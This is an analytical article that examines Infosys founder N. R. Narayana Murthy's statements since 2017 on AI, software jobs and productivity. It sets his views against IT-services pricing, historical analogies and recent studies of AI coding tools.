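# N. R. Narayana Murthy on AI, jobs and productivity in Indian IT services

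## Murthy, the Indian IT business and his early remarks on AI

N. R. Narayana Murthy founded Infosys, one of India's largest IT services companies, in 1981 and is now its chairman emeritus. Infosys and rivals such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) build, test, run and maintain software for other companies, mostly abroad. When Murthy led Infosys, India's IT exports were only $6–8 billion and the industry was growing 50–60% a year, according to Business Today's *How Narayana Murthy's era, Sikka's stint and Salil's tenure differed* (2026). He no longer runs the company, but he and his family own about 4% of it. The brokerage Motilal Oswal lists his stake at 0.40% in June 2026, his wife Sudha Murty's at 0.92%, and those of his children Rohan and Akshata at 1.63% and 1.04%. A grandson, Ekagrah Rohan Murty (2026), declared another 1.5 million shares through a guardian in *Annual declaration by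 Promoter*. At the late-November share price in Upstox's *Infosys Shareholding Pattern* (2026), the family's shares are worth roughly ₹166 billion, a little under $2 billion.

Murthy has spoken publicly about AI and jobs at least a dozen times since 2017. For most of that time he has held that AI will make programmers more productive, and that the work will change but not run out. As a founder of Infosys, he knows the industry well but also has a stake in its future, so his view should be checked against how firms like Infosys make money.

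### How Indian IT services earn money

Murthy explained his business idea in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of N.R. Narayana Murthy, part 2 of 2* (2020). Around 1980, a new class of cheaper computers let individual departments of Western companies run their own systems, and he expected those departments to want custom software. Indian engineering colleges were producing good graduates who "hardly had any jobs". His first company, Softronics, tried to sell software in India but closed in less than a year because the country had hardly any computers. Infosys sold to the United States instead. Its first client made software for clothing companies, and Murthy's engineers rebuilt the product for larger machines.

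Kashish, who writes Plotlines, a newsletter on what Indian executives tell investors, describes the model that grew out of this as taking work that costs $150 an hour in New York, giving it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keeping the difference. Firms grew by adding engineers. By March 2023 the sector, including outsourced office work, employed 5.4 million people and had yearly revenue of about $245 billion, according to Shalini Urs in *AI and India's IT Odyssey*.

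Many of the added engineers were freshers, the Indian term for new graduates in their first job. Murthy told the museum that every technical recruit at Infosys took a 23-week residential course in Mysore, on a campus that could train about 25,000 engineers a year. According to IANS's report on his latest lecture, *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator into a job* (2026), routine coding, testing and documentation made up a big part of the industry's workforce model. These tasks suit beginners because someone more senior can specify them in advance and check them afterwards.

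"Our business is a people business," Murthy said in the same oral history. Infosys' *Integrated Annual Report for the Financial Year 2025-26* (2026) supports this, with employee costs of ₹732 billion at the parent company, or 49% of its ₹1,488 billion revenue.

Effort-based billing, in which the client pays for the number of people or hours the work takes, covers only part of the industry's business, though people often describe the whole industry this way. At the parent company of the Infosys group, fixed-price contracts brought in 58% of revenue in each of the last two financial years, so contracts that charge by time or by unit of work made up at most 42%. Effort still underlies many of the fixed prices, though. To measure progress on such a job, Infosys often compares the effort or cost so far with the total it expects. Where a service has no price of its own, the company usually estimates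 one as expected cost plus a margin. These are accounting rules and don't prove that its salespeople quote the same way, but they suggest that Infosys sizes a job by the labour in it.

Outcome-based pricing cuts that link because the client pays for an agreed result, however many people or hours it took. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of the IT services firm Tech Mahindra, gave investors an example that Kashish quotes. A client that hands over its accounts-payable department would buy "service tokens", each covering one part of the process, and the mix of people and software behind a token could change over time. A fixed-price contract works somewhat like this while it lasts. If AI halves the hours, the supplier keeps the saving until renewal, when the client can ask for it back. Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, expects clients to succeed. On existing services, he said, "the productivity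 will get passed back to the client largely". He has also said that outcome-based pricing may spread over time, but he did not expect the whole model to change within a year or so. Murthy wants firms to move to outcome-based pricing. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *印孚瑟斯創辦人穆爾蒂喊話IT產業* that Murthy used his lecture of 4 December 2026 to urge them to give up billing by heads or hours.

### What AI does to headcount and revenue

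One identity explains why AI matters so much to this business:

**headcount = work delivered ÷ output per worker**

Whatever one believes about AI, a firm whose engineers each produce more needs more work to keep them all. In an invented example, 100 engineers each deliver 10 units of work a year, 1,000 in total, where a unit might be one tested piece of a program. If AI raises output to 15 units per engineer, the same 1,000 units need only 67 engineers (1,000 ÷ 15, rounded up). To keep all 100, the firm has to find 1,500 units of work, 50% more than before. If work grows by only 20%, the firm needs 80 engineers.

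Suppose the firm charges $50,000 a year for each engineer, or $5,000 per unit, and spends $30,000 on each engineer. This example leaves out the cost of the AI tools.

| Case | Engineers | Units | Revenue | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 | $5.00m | $3.00m | $2.00m |
| With AI, effort-based billing | 67 | 1,000 | $3.35m | $2.01m | $1.34m |
| With AI, outcome-based, same price per unit | 67 | 1,000 | $5.00m | $2.01m | $2.99m |
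| With AI, outcome-based, price 20% lower | 67 | 1,000 | $4.00m | $2.01m | $1.99m |
| With AI, effort-based billing, 50% more work | 100 | 1,500 | $5.00m | $3.00m | $2.00m |

A firm that adopts AI loses a third of its income under effort-based billing, unless it can raise its rates. Under outcome-based pricing, it keeps its revenue and its surplus grows by half if the client doesn't bargain. A discount of one fifth cancels that gain. Such a discount is realistic. C. Vijayakumar, chief executive of HCL Technologies, told investors that a deal once worth $100 million would now be "maybe 80 million", which he called a rough figure.

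Outcome-based pricing does not directly help the engineers. The firm needs 67 of them for 1,000 units under either system, and the pricing only determines who keeps the saving. Jobs survive if the amount of work grows as fast as output per worker.

That condition is easier to meet than "50% more work" sounds. In the last row of the table, the client gets 50% more software and still pays $5 million. If suppliers pass on the whole saving, all 100 engineers keep their jobs as long as clients spend as much as before. If clients instead buy the same amount of software for less, a third of the engineers have nothing to do. So much of Murthy's optimism depends on a guess that clients have a long list of software they would buy if it were cheaper.

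The early signs from the industry are mixed. Vijayakumar said that HCL's revenue had grown 4–5% over a couple of years while its headcount had not grown. He also estimated that AI could disrupt 40% of the industry's business, and that this part could shrink by 3–5% a year for a few years. Sanghrajka said new AI work was coming in at better prices, although Infosys's volumes were soft.

### "More hype than reality": December 2017

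In December 2017, Murthy spoke to students at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, one of the country's leading engineering colleges. According to BloombergQuint's *Narayana Murthy Dismisses AI Threat As Hype*, he called the talk about automation and AI "much more hype than the reality, at-least in the software services". He limited this claim to his own industry.

He had another explanation for the industry's troubles. Clients in rich countries had already invested heavily in IT, he said, and were waiting to see the benefits before spending again. Such slumps came every few years. He was more worried about pay. Freshers' salaries had not changed in seven years, while those of senior staff had risen by as much as 1,000%, and he asked the people at the top to make sacrifices.

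Some evidence at the time was against him. NASSCOM, the industry's trade body, was warning that hiring had slowed, and some firms conceded that they needed fewer people for the same revenue, which meant output per worker was already rising. BloombergQuint also cited industry reports attributing a steep fall in hiring to automation.

The slump ended when clients started spending again, as a cyclical slump should. In 2017 the industry had just over 4 million direct employees and about $150 billion of revenue. The figures Urs gives for 2023 are higher by roughly 35% for employment and 63% for revenue. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not cover quite the same businesses, but revenue per worker seems to have risen by about a fifth while the industry added more than a million people. "More hype than reality" was a good forecast for the next five years. But the automation of 2017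 could not write a working program from a description in plain English, so the episode is weak evidence about later tools.

### ChatGPT and the human mind: spring 2023

At some point Murthy's message changed. Analytics India Magazine's topic page on him lists an undated story headlined "Narayana Murthy Is Now Pro AI, Says It Will Create More Jobs". The story appears above the 2017 one in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest, starting around April 2024. It could therefore have been published at any time in a span of more than six years, so it doesn't show whether he changed his mind before or after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

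In 2017 Murthy doubted that AI would have much effect on software services. Someone who says AI will create jobs accepts that the effect will be large and is betting that the amount of work will grow enough to offset it. The two positions are easy to confuse because both are reassuring, but the second is bolder and needs more evidence.

In March 2023, at NASSCOM's annual Technology and Leadership Forum, Murthy called ChatGPT a good thing and said his son had introduced him to it a few months earlier. He said it supplies the knowledge and the user builds on it with his own creativity. In April he told CNBC that "there is nothing that can beat the human mind". Storyboard18's *Nothing can beat the human mind, not even ChatGPT, says Narayana Murthy* (2023) reports both occasions.

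Murthy argued that AI "will never replace humans". He gave the example of two students who can both use ChatGPT, so neither gains an edge from having it. One hands in what the program wrote, while the other builds on it with something of his own and impresses the teacher more. "The lazy guys will get C," Murthy said, and only smart people would get an A. He added that programmers had also feared for their jobs when program generators arrived in 1977–78, but that the losses never came.

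The comparison with students is sensible advice for anyone competing with other users of the same tool, but it is incomplete as an argument about employment. Grades rank students against each other, and a class keeps all its students however good their essays get, whereas an employer with a fixed amount of work needs fewer engineers as each one produces more. If AI raises everyone's output by half, the best programmers are still the best, but the firm in the example above needs only 67 of them. Murthy's answer was that the human mind is flexible and had moved on to bigger problems in the 1970s once machines took over the smaller ones. The comparison with students does not address whether there are enough bigger problems, or enough clients willing to pay for solving them.

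### His later statements by date

- **November 2023:** AI is about "augmenting the capacity of human mind", he said in remarks that appear in Storyboard18's *If you plan to attack some other nation and use AI there* (2023).
- **Early 2024:** He told Urs that people must keep the final say over self-learning algorithms.
- **May 2024:** In an interview, he compared AI with earlier programming tools.
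- **5 February 2025, Sai University, Chennai:** AI may replace certain jobs but will create others at a higher level, according to The New Indian Express' *AI will transform jobs, not eliminate them* (2025).
- **2025, TiEcon Mumbai:** He complained of ordinary programs "touted as AI", in a talk covered by Outlook Business' *AI Reality Check! Narayana Murthy Debunks Artificial Intelligence 'Hype'*.
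- **June 2025:** Programmers will solve bigger and more complex problems, he said in an interview about ChatGPT that features in Oneindia's *Narayana Murthy Praises ChatGPT For Boosting Productivity, Sees AI As Job Creator*.
- **December 2025, IIT Bombay's Techfest:** Routine jobs will go, but businesses that use AI to assist their workers can expand and hire, Storyboard18 reported.
- **February 2026, Bengaluru:** "Technology will never reduce jobs at the macro level", in the words that Telecomlive's *Narayana Murthy calms fears over AI* quotes.
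- **4 December 2026, IIT Gandhinagar:** India's task is to turn AI "from a job eliminator into a job creator", he said in the lecture that IANS covered.

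## The argument from earlier technologies

Murthy defends his optimism mainly with history. He says that twice in his working life people expected computers to eliminate a kind of job, and that employment grew both times. His examples are a family of programming tools from the 1970s and the arrival of computers in banks.

### Programming tools and "bigger problems"

In May 2024 the news site Moneycontrol interviewed Murthy at an event of the Infosys Science Foundation. He called the worry about AI replacing jobs "overblown", according to NDTV's *Narayana Murthy Was Asked How AI Will Hurt Job Prospects. His Response*, and compared AI with CASE tools. The letters stand for computer-aided software engineering, meaning programs that automate parts of designing and writing other programs. Business Today's *If only we are smart enough* gives his argument at more length. It has four steps:

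1. CASE tools and program generators came in 1975 and did "some requirement definition, some database design".
2. Everybody said they would finish off the job opportunities of young people in software.
3. People then chose to attack bigger and more complex problems, which the tools couldn't handle.
4. Some programmers used the tools as assistants, and the software industry "exploded".

He expects the same from AI, provided people "tame" it and use it to do more.

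In the same interview, Murthy said AI will take away jobs in driving and in operating machines in hazardous places such as nuclear reactors, and he expected it to play a large part in remote surgery. None of these 2024 examples was a software job. IANS reported that by his lecture of 4 December 2026 he had included his own industry, saying AI is increasingly replacing routine coding, testing and documentation.

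Murthy's concession that AI can end driving jobs also limits his argument from history, because it means the good outcomes of earlier technologies do not by themselves guarantee a good outcome for software. He needs a separate reason to think software is different, which he gives in the third step of his argument.

His account of the 1970s is broadly fair, though the dates are approximate. In 2023 he dated program generators to 1977–78, and the name CASE became common only in the 1980s. Some of these tools let an analyst record a system's requirements and data in a fixed notation, then checked them for gaps and contradictions. Others turned a specification of that kind into code, usually for standard jobs such as data-entry screens and reports. They fell short because someone still had to write a complete specification in the tool's notation, which for anything unusual was about as hard as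 writing the program. Programmers also often changed the generated code by hand, so it no longer matched the specification. And a generator could do only what its makers had built into it, so it could never help with the harder work that programmers moved on to.

Indian software employment grew afterwards, from almost nothing around 1980 to about 4 million in 2017. But CASE tools explain little of that growth, which came from Western demand for custom software and the low cost of Indian engineers. With demand rising that fast, a tool that saved some programming time could hardly have shrunk the workforce. The episode shows that automating part of programming doesn't have to reduce the number of programmers, but it is much weaker evidence about an industry where demand is growing slowly and tools are improving fast.

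### Computers in banks

Murthy gave his second example in June 2025, again to Moneycontrol. He said that when computers came to banking, everybody predicted job losses. The Mainstream's *Infosys founder NR Narayana Murthy dismisses AI job elimination fears* quotes him as saying that instead "jobs have multiplied by a factor of 40 to 50". Angel One's *How N.R. Narayana Murthy Sees AI as a Growth Driver* applies the figure to British and American banks, and adds that bank workers in Britain went on strike over computers in the 1970s.

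Murthy returned to the example of banks in December 2025, at IIT Bombay's Techfest. He said British unions first opposed the automation of core banking but changed their minds after long talks with researchers and the industry. (A core banking system keeps all of a bank's accounts in one central place, instead of in separate ledgers at each branch. Infosys sells one, called Finacle.) Kawale reported in Business Standard that Murthy said automation meant staff "could go home on time", because until then they had been unable to close the books even at 10 pm. Shorter hours are a real gain for the clerks, but they don't bear on how many clerks a bank needs.

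Murthy made the argument most fully in a talk in Bengaluru on 27 February 2026. He said that core banking raised fears of mass redundancies, but bank employment then grew, first in the United Kingdom and later in India, because better efficiency let banks expand their services. Accounts of the talk agree on what he said but describe the setting differently. *Narayana Murthy AI jobs view says tech creates work* (Kumar, 2026) relays a Business Standard report that places it at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Bangalore. Telecomlive reports that he spoke at the 25th anniversary of the technology firm Ittiam Systems, in conversation with IIIT Bangalore's founding director, S. Sadagopan.

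The factor of 40 to 50 cannot be right for Britain or the United States. British financial firms of every kind employ a little over a million people today. If that number had grown fortyfold since the 1970s, the whole sector would have had fewer than 30,000 workers then, and Barclays alone had more than that. American banks had around a million employees in the early 1970s, and forty times that would be about a quarter of all the jobs in the country now. Perhaps Murthy was thinking of transactions or accounts, which may well have grown that much.

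The weaker claim that bank jobs grew after computers came is partly true for India. But the government had nationalised the largest banks in 1969 and pushed them to open branches, and the number of branches rose from roughly 8,000 to 60,000 by 1991. Most of those branches ran on paper, so computers don't account for the clerks hired to staff them. When computers spread around the turn of the century, staff numbers at first fell. In an undated speech published by the Parliament of India, a member complained that voluntary retirements had reduced the number of bank employees and that the government had stopped recruitment, and blamed policy rather than computers.

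Employment at Indian commercial banks eventually grew again, from somewhat under a million people in the early 2000s to more than one and a half million twenty years later. Private banks, which the government had begun to license again after opening up the economy in 1991, did most of the hiring. They could hardly have served so many new customers with paper ledgers, so some of the growth was due to computers. It is hard to say how much, because liberalisation and rising incomes would have brought in customers anyway.

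American cash machines are a cleaner test of Murthy's argument, and their early history supports it. A branch with a cash machine needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers kept rising for years. Then customers moved to online banking, branches closed and teller jobs fell steeply. Both technologies automated the same work, but online banking also removed most of the reason to have staffed branches.

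### Do the harder problems stay out of reach?

In 2024 Murthy said that in the 1970s "the code generator couldn't keep up". His claim is about speed, which researchers have measured for today's tools.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software. It times the people and measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, define a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon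 doubles about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If this continued until late 2027, it would reach around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A programmer who took on a problem three times as long to stay ahead of the tool would gain less than six months, a situation programmers never faced with CASE tools.

The trend is more certain than the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. At such a pace, even an error of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given length by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation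 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute tasks, so early progress through that range was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumed, and the increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is entirely above that point.

A more serious doubt is that success on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google have reported about their own staff's use of AI. He used a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an extrapolated horizon of eight hours would reliably handle about 15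 minutes of actual research work. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If commercial software projects are as messy as research at an AI company, Murthy's programmers have more time than METR's trend suggests.

How well models perform depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Companies train models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. Models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at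 scoring philosophical arguments.

Some problems do remain beyond the tools, but "bigger" describes them poorly. Models are improving fastest on programs with a clear specification and a good set of tests, even large ones. A small program for a client who can't say what it should do may remain difficult for them for longer. This is awkward for an industry that built its workforce on tasks a senior engineer could specify in advance and check afterwards.

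### What would be left for people to do

Murthy's answer, given in the February 2026 talk, is that once AI does the coding, professionals will spend more time on "defining requirements clearly" and "framing problems accurately". He added that clients' old systems will still need maintenance. Both remarks appear in The Mainstream's *Narayana Murthy highlights AI’s role in driving productivity and new-age skills*. METR's results on judgment support the first point. The second is less convincing, since AI can work on old code too. One could add that a bank whose payment system fails wants a supplier who will repair it and bear the cost, and such a supplier will want people who understand what it delivered.

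In his first point, Murthy is counting on requirement definition to remain human work, but by his own account CASE tools already did it in 1975. They did it badly, and it has stayed human work for fifty years. Still, toolmakers have been trying to automate it for as long as he has been in the business.

Even if people keep this work, it may not occupy all of them. Suppose that defining requirements, checking results and dealing with the client take 30 of every 100 hours on a project, and AI does the other 70. The firm would then need more than three times as many projects to keep everyone busy.

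Industry leaders expect demand to grow. Wipro's strategy chief, Hari Shetty, predicted that AI would increase demand for software services and create more jobs than it eliminates, the Lokmat Times reported. K. Krithivasan, chief executive of TCS, said clients would reinvest what AI saves them, according to Storyboard18. Both men's companies sell these services, and Krithivasan had just reported that TCS's headcount fell by 11,151 in a single quarter. Investors were not persuaded, and in February 2026, the month of Murthy's talk, the index of Indian IT shares was down 21% and heading for its worst month in nearly 23 years.

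His claim in that talk that technology "will never reduce jobs at the macro level" is also unclear. If "macro" means the whole economy, the claim could be true even if Infosys and its rivals employ fewer people. Telephone exchanges once employed a great many operators. Automatic switching eliminated nearly all of those jobs, but total employment kept growing. An engineer in Bengaluru has more reason to care about jobs in IT services than about total employment.

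Nandan Nilekani, Murthy's co-founder and now the chairman of Infosys, reads the history differently. At an investor event that same month, he went through the industry's past transitions, from mainframes to the cloud, and Business Today (2026) summed up his message about AI as "a structural break". NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, warns in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) that on a business-as-usual path, employment in technology services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, though it could also rise if India acts strategically.

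In February 2026, S. Gopalakrishnan, another Infosys co-founder, gave a timetable for the optimistic view. He expected the industry's headcount to fall for a year or two, because firms would not replace people who left, and then to grow again (Jain and Pratiksha, 2026, *IT industry headcount may fall in next 1-2 yrs, says Infosys Gopalakrishnan*). On that forecast, growth should resume by early 2028.

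## Productivity: ChatGPT, coding studies and working hours

The number of engineers the industry needs depends on how much more each one produces with AI. The one figure Murthy has given for that gain comes from his own work. In June 2025 he told Moneycontrol that he used to spend 25–30 hours preparing a lecture, because the theme and sub-themes had to fit together and lead to a strong message. With ChatGPT, he could improve a draft in five hours. NDTV's *From 30 Hours To 5* quotes him saying this raised his productivity "by as much as five times".

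Murthy's son Rohan told him that getting the right output from ChatGPT requires asking the right question, and Murthy concluded that "the smartness is in defining the requirement well", according to Gulf News' *Is ChatGPT the secret behind Infosys founder’s 5x productivity boost?* This was familiar work to him from IT services, where defining requirements means working out what a client needs a program to do.

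The saving may well be real, since most people edit faster than they write. But Murthy estimated the time himself and also judged the result, and five hours of improving a draft may not accomplish everything that the earlier 25–30 hours did. Flaws also matter less in a lecture than in a program, because a lecture can succeed despite a weak paragraph and doesn't need years of maintenance.

If engineers' output rose fivefold, as Murthy's did, employment would stay the same only if the amount of work also grew fivefold.

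### From lectures to programs

In the same interview, Murthy applied his experience to software, saying he expects AI to produce the "skeletons" of programs, making it "extremely easy for the mass programmer" to write high-quality code, Deccan Herald reported. He also expects programmers and analysts to learn to define more complex requirements.

Murthy gave a slightly different account in a talk at Delhi University on 18 February 2026. According to a transcript, *Leadership Lessons from My Life Journey* (2026), he said that simple code generation "will be automatically done". He said the biggest problem in software services is requirement definition, which means putting a problem in a form that AI can understand "and then automate the downstream".

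The change matters for the people he calls mass programmers. In the 2025 account, their job is to turn the skeleton into a finished program. If AI automates everything after the requirement is defined, that job disappears and they have to become analysts. Murthy said that "more and more of us" will need training in defining requirements, but there may not be enough of that work for all of them.

### What programmers gain in trials

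Cui and colleagues ran three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The tool was GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as a developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, according to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Separate estimates for two of the companies were lower. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives them as 12.9–21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% more at Accenture. (A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a project.)

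METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract that Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers still believed that AI had made them faster.

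That mistake is a reason to be cautious about Murthy's own figure. A fall from 25 hours to five is too large to be purely imaginary, but people who didn't time their work can be wrong even about the direction of a smaller change.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, including agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, such as editing files and running tests. The data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the original study took 18% less time and the 47 new ones took 4% less (METR 2026). Neither result is clearly different from zero, and the confidence interval for the returning group runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

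METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. So a gain as large as Murthy's, or twice that, is believable on a task that suits the tool, but it is weak evidence of the average gain over a year's work.

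The best evidence on the agents of 2026 from inside a company comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January. They used the record of colleagues who never used either tool to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than that through the end of April, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain did not clearly fade. The adopters already had older versions of Copilot, so this gain is in addition to any from those versions.

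Engineers chose whether to adopt the tools rather than being assigned them at random, and those about to have a busy spring may have been keener to try them. The researchers ran the same calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, which is reassuring. They acknowledge that they work for a company that sells one of the tools.

### Why a large gain in code becomes a small gain in software

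A client can't yet use a merged pull request. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The study isn't randomised either, but it applies one method to three generations of tools.

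Autocomplete, the kind of tool in Cui's trials, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended took it to 180%. Newer tools have clearly overtaken the Copilot that Cui and colleagues tested. But the gains shrink on the way to the user:

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
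|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it is ready, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps. If coding takes 40 of a hypothetical project's 100 hours and AI makes it five times as fast, the project still takes 68 hours, so output per hour rises by 47% instead of 400%.

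Code review can even get slower. The analytics firm Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers, and by May 2026 their review times, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster than their output, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the research. This is expensive for an IT services firm because it usually pays for the repairs itself under a fixed-price contract.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, found a similar gap between self-contained tasks and real work. They pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity published up to 2025. The average gain was 0.73 standard deviations (a measure of the spread in results) in laboratory experiments, but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short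 and self-contained. Writing a lecture alone and from scratch, as Murthy did, is more like those tasks than like changing a bank's payment system.

Most of these results are already old. Even the Microsoft data stop in April 2026, and at METR's rate of doubling, the length of task that models can handle more than quadrupled between then and December. I would not be surprised if the average gain were now well above 24%. How much of it reaches clients depends on whether AI also takes over the reviewing, and I don't think anything measured so far supports a fivefold gain in finished software.

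### Mass programmers or smarter minds

Murthy has made two claims about who benefits from AI tools. In June 2025 he named the mass programmer. On 26 February 2026, in a joint interview with Aditya Puri, the former head of HDFC Bank, he said that "a smarter mind will get better quality and better level of productivity" from them. The title of the transcript, *AI Hype Must Cool Down!* (2026), comes from a view Puri expressed. The phrase "sharper, more disciplined minds" in the video's description is a paraphrase, although Murthy did recommend discipline. He told young people not to worry, because "the world will not end for smart and hardworking people".

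Both claims can be true if all programmers gain and the best gain most. But a tool that mainly helps ordinary programmers narrows the gap between them and the best, while one that mainly helps smarter programmers widens it, so an employer would hire differently in each case.

Studies that count output mostly found larger gains for the mass programmer. Less experienced developers gained more in Cui's trials, and less active ones gained more in Demirer's data. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains among junior engineers and senior managers than among mid-level engineers. Some employees there expected otherwise. One engineer said the tools especially suited senior developers, who can break work into pieces and check the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as well. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but they had so few studies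 that they could easily have missed one.

These gains are percentages, and the same increase in output is a larger percentage for someone who starts low. If a junior goes from 10 units of work to 13 and a senior from 20 to 24, the junior has gained 30% and the senior only 20%, but the senior's lead has grown from 10 units to 11. Murthy could therefore be right about smarter minds if gains are measured in units of work.

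Murthy gets better support from a study of whether people succeed at all. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices achieved verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the difference lay between novices and everyone else, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as good as mastery.

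This is somewhat circular, since Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people phrased their instructions, and precise instructions also make success more likely. But the value of precise instructions is close to Murthy's own point about asking the right question. The division of labour also fits his account, since users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

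The same data contain bad news for his industry. The expertise that counted was knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce ranks as an expert even without knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success rate of 34%, against 29% for everyone else. If the skill lies in defining the requirement, the client's own staff may have more of it than an engineer in Bengaluru. They are unlikely to rebuild a core banking system this way, but they may stop outsourcing small jobs.

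These studies compare people by experience, activity or knowledge of a task, without measuring intelligence, and a bright fresher can score low on all three.

### Longer hours and more output per hour

Before Murthy said much about AI and productivity, he was better known for calling for longer working hours. The Week's *Work 70 hours a week, Infosys founder Narayana Murthy tells youth* (2023) reported that in October 2023 he said "India's work productivity is one of the lowest in the world" and urged young people to work 70 hours a week. He was speaking to Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, on a podcast by the investment firm 3one4 Capital. He also called technology a "great leveller" that "has to be embraced", but Analytics India Magazine's *Narayana Murthy Urges Youth to Work 70 Hours a Week* reports no link between this view and his call for a 70-hour week.

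The word "productivity" can mean output per worker or output per hour, and the two are related in a simple way:

**output per worker = hours worked × output per hour**

Going from 40 hours a week to 70 raises output per worker by 75% if people work as well in the seventieth hour as in the first, but it doesn't raise output per hour. If India's weakness is low output per hour, longer weeks only make up for it. There may be easier gains within the existing week. Lim (2023), in *Infosys founder Narayana Murthy wants young workers to have a 70-hour work*, cites a survey by Slack and Qualtrics in which Indian workers spent 43% of their time trying to look busy, against 32% worldwide. If these figures are accurate, reducing India's share to the world average would give it 19% more real work in the same hours.

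AI should raise output per hour, but in studies that count output per worker, longer hours can look like the same gain. The software company Multitudes found that engineers using AI merged 27.2% more pull requests and also made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours, Scientific American reported. Some of the apparent gain from AI may therefore come from work outside normal hours.

Murthy came closer to a connection at the Bengaluru Tech Summit later in 2023. According to Storyboard18, he said that the only insurance for companies like Infosys was a mindset that "constantly innovates on improving productivity", and that firms with it need not worry about ChatGPT. He was talking about better methods and did not mention hours. In Kolkata on 15 December 2024, he again called technology a great leveller, saying that it narrows the gap between rich and poor, and gave financial inclusion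 as the example. Upstox's *Narayana Murthy bats for AI, calls technology great leveller* (2024) reports that he also called for hard work in that speech, saying that it creates opportunities for the less fortunate. He presented both technology and hard work as ways to help the less fortunate, but did not say how one affects the need for the other.

He was more precise at Delhi University in February 2026, when the interviewer asked whether long hours necessarily lead to productivity. He replied that hard work "means using that time productively". He would accept a shorter week for people who finish five days' work in four and a half, as long as they raise their productivity by 5% or 8% every year. He said outcomes counted "rather than the time you spend", and he wants IT firms to charge clients on the same basis.

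By that rule, AI could justify shorter hours. If merged pull requests are a fair measure, the Microsoft adopters got 24% more done in a day, enough to finish five days' work in about four. Murthy has not drawn this conclusion. When he spoke about AI with Puri eight days later, he advised mastering the tools through "smart and hard work".

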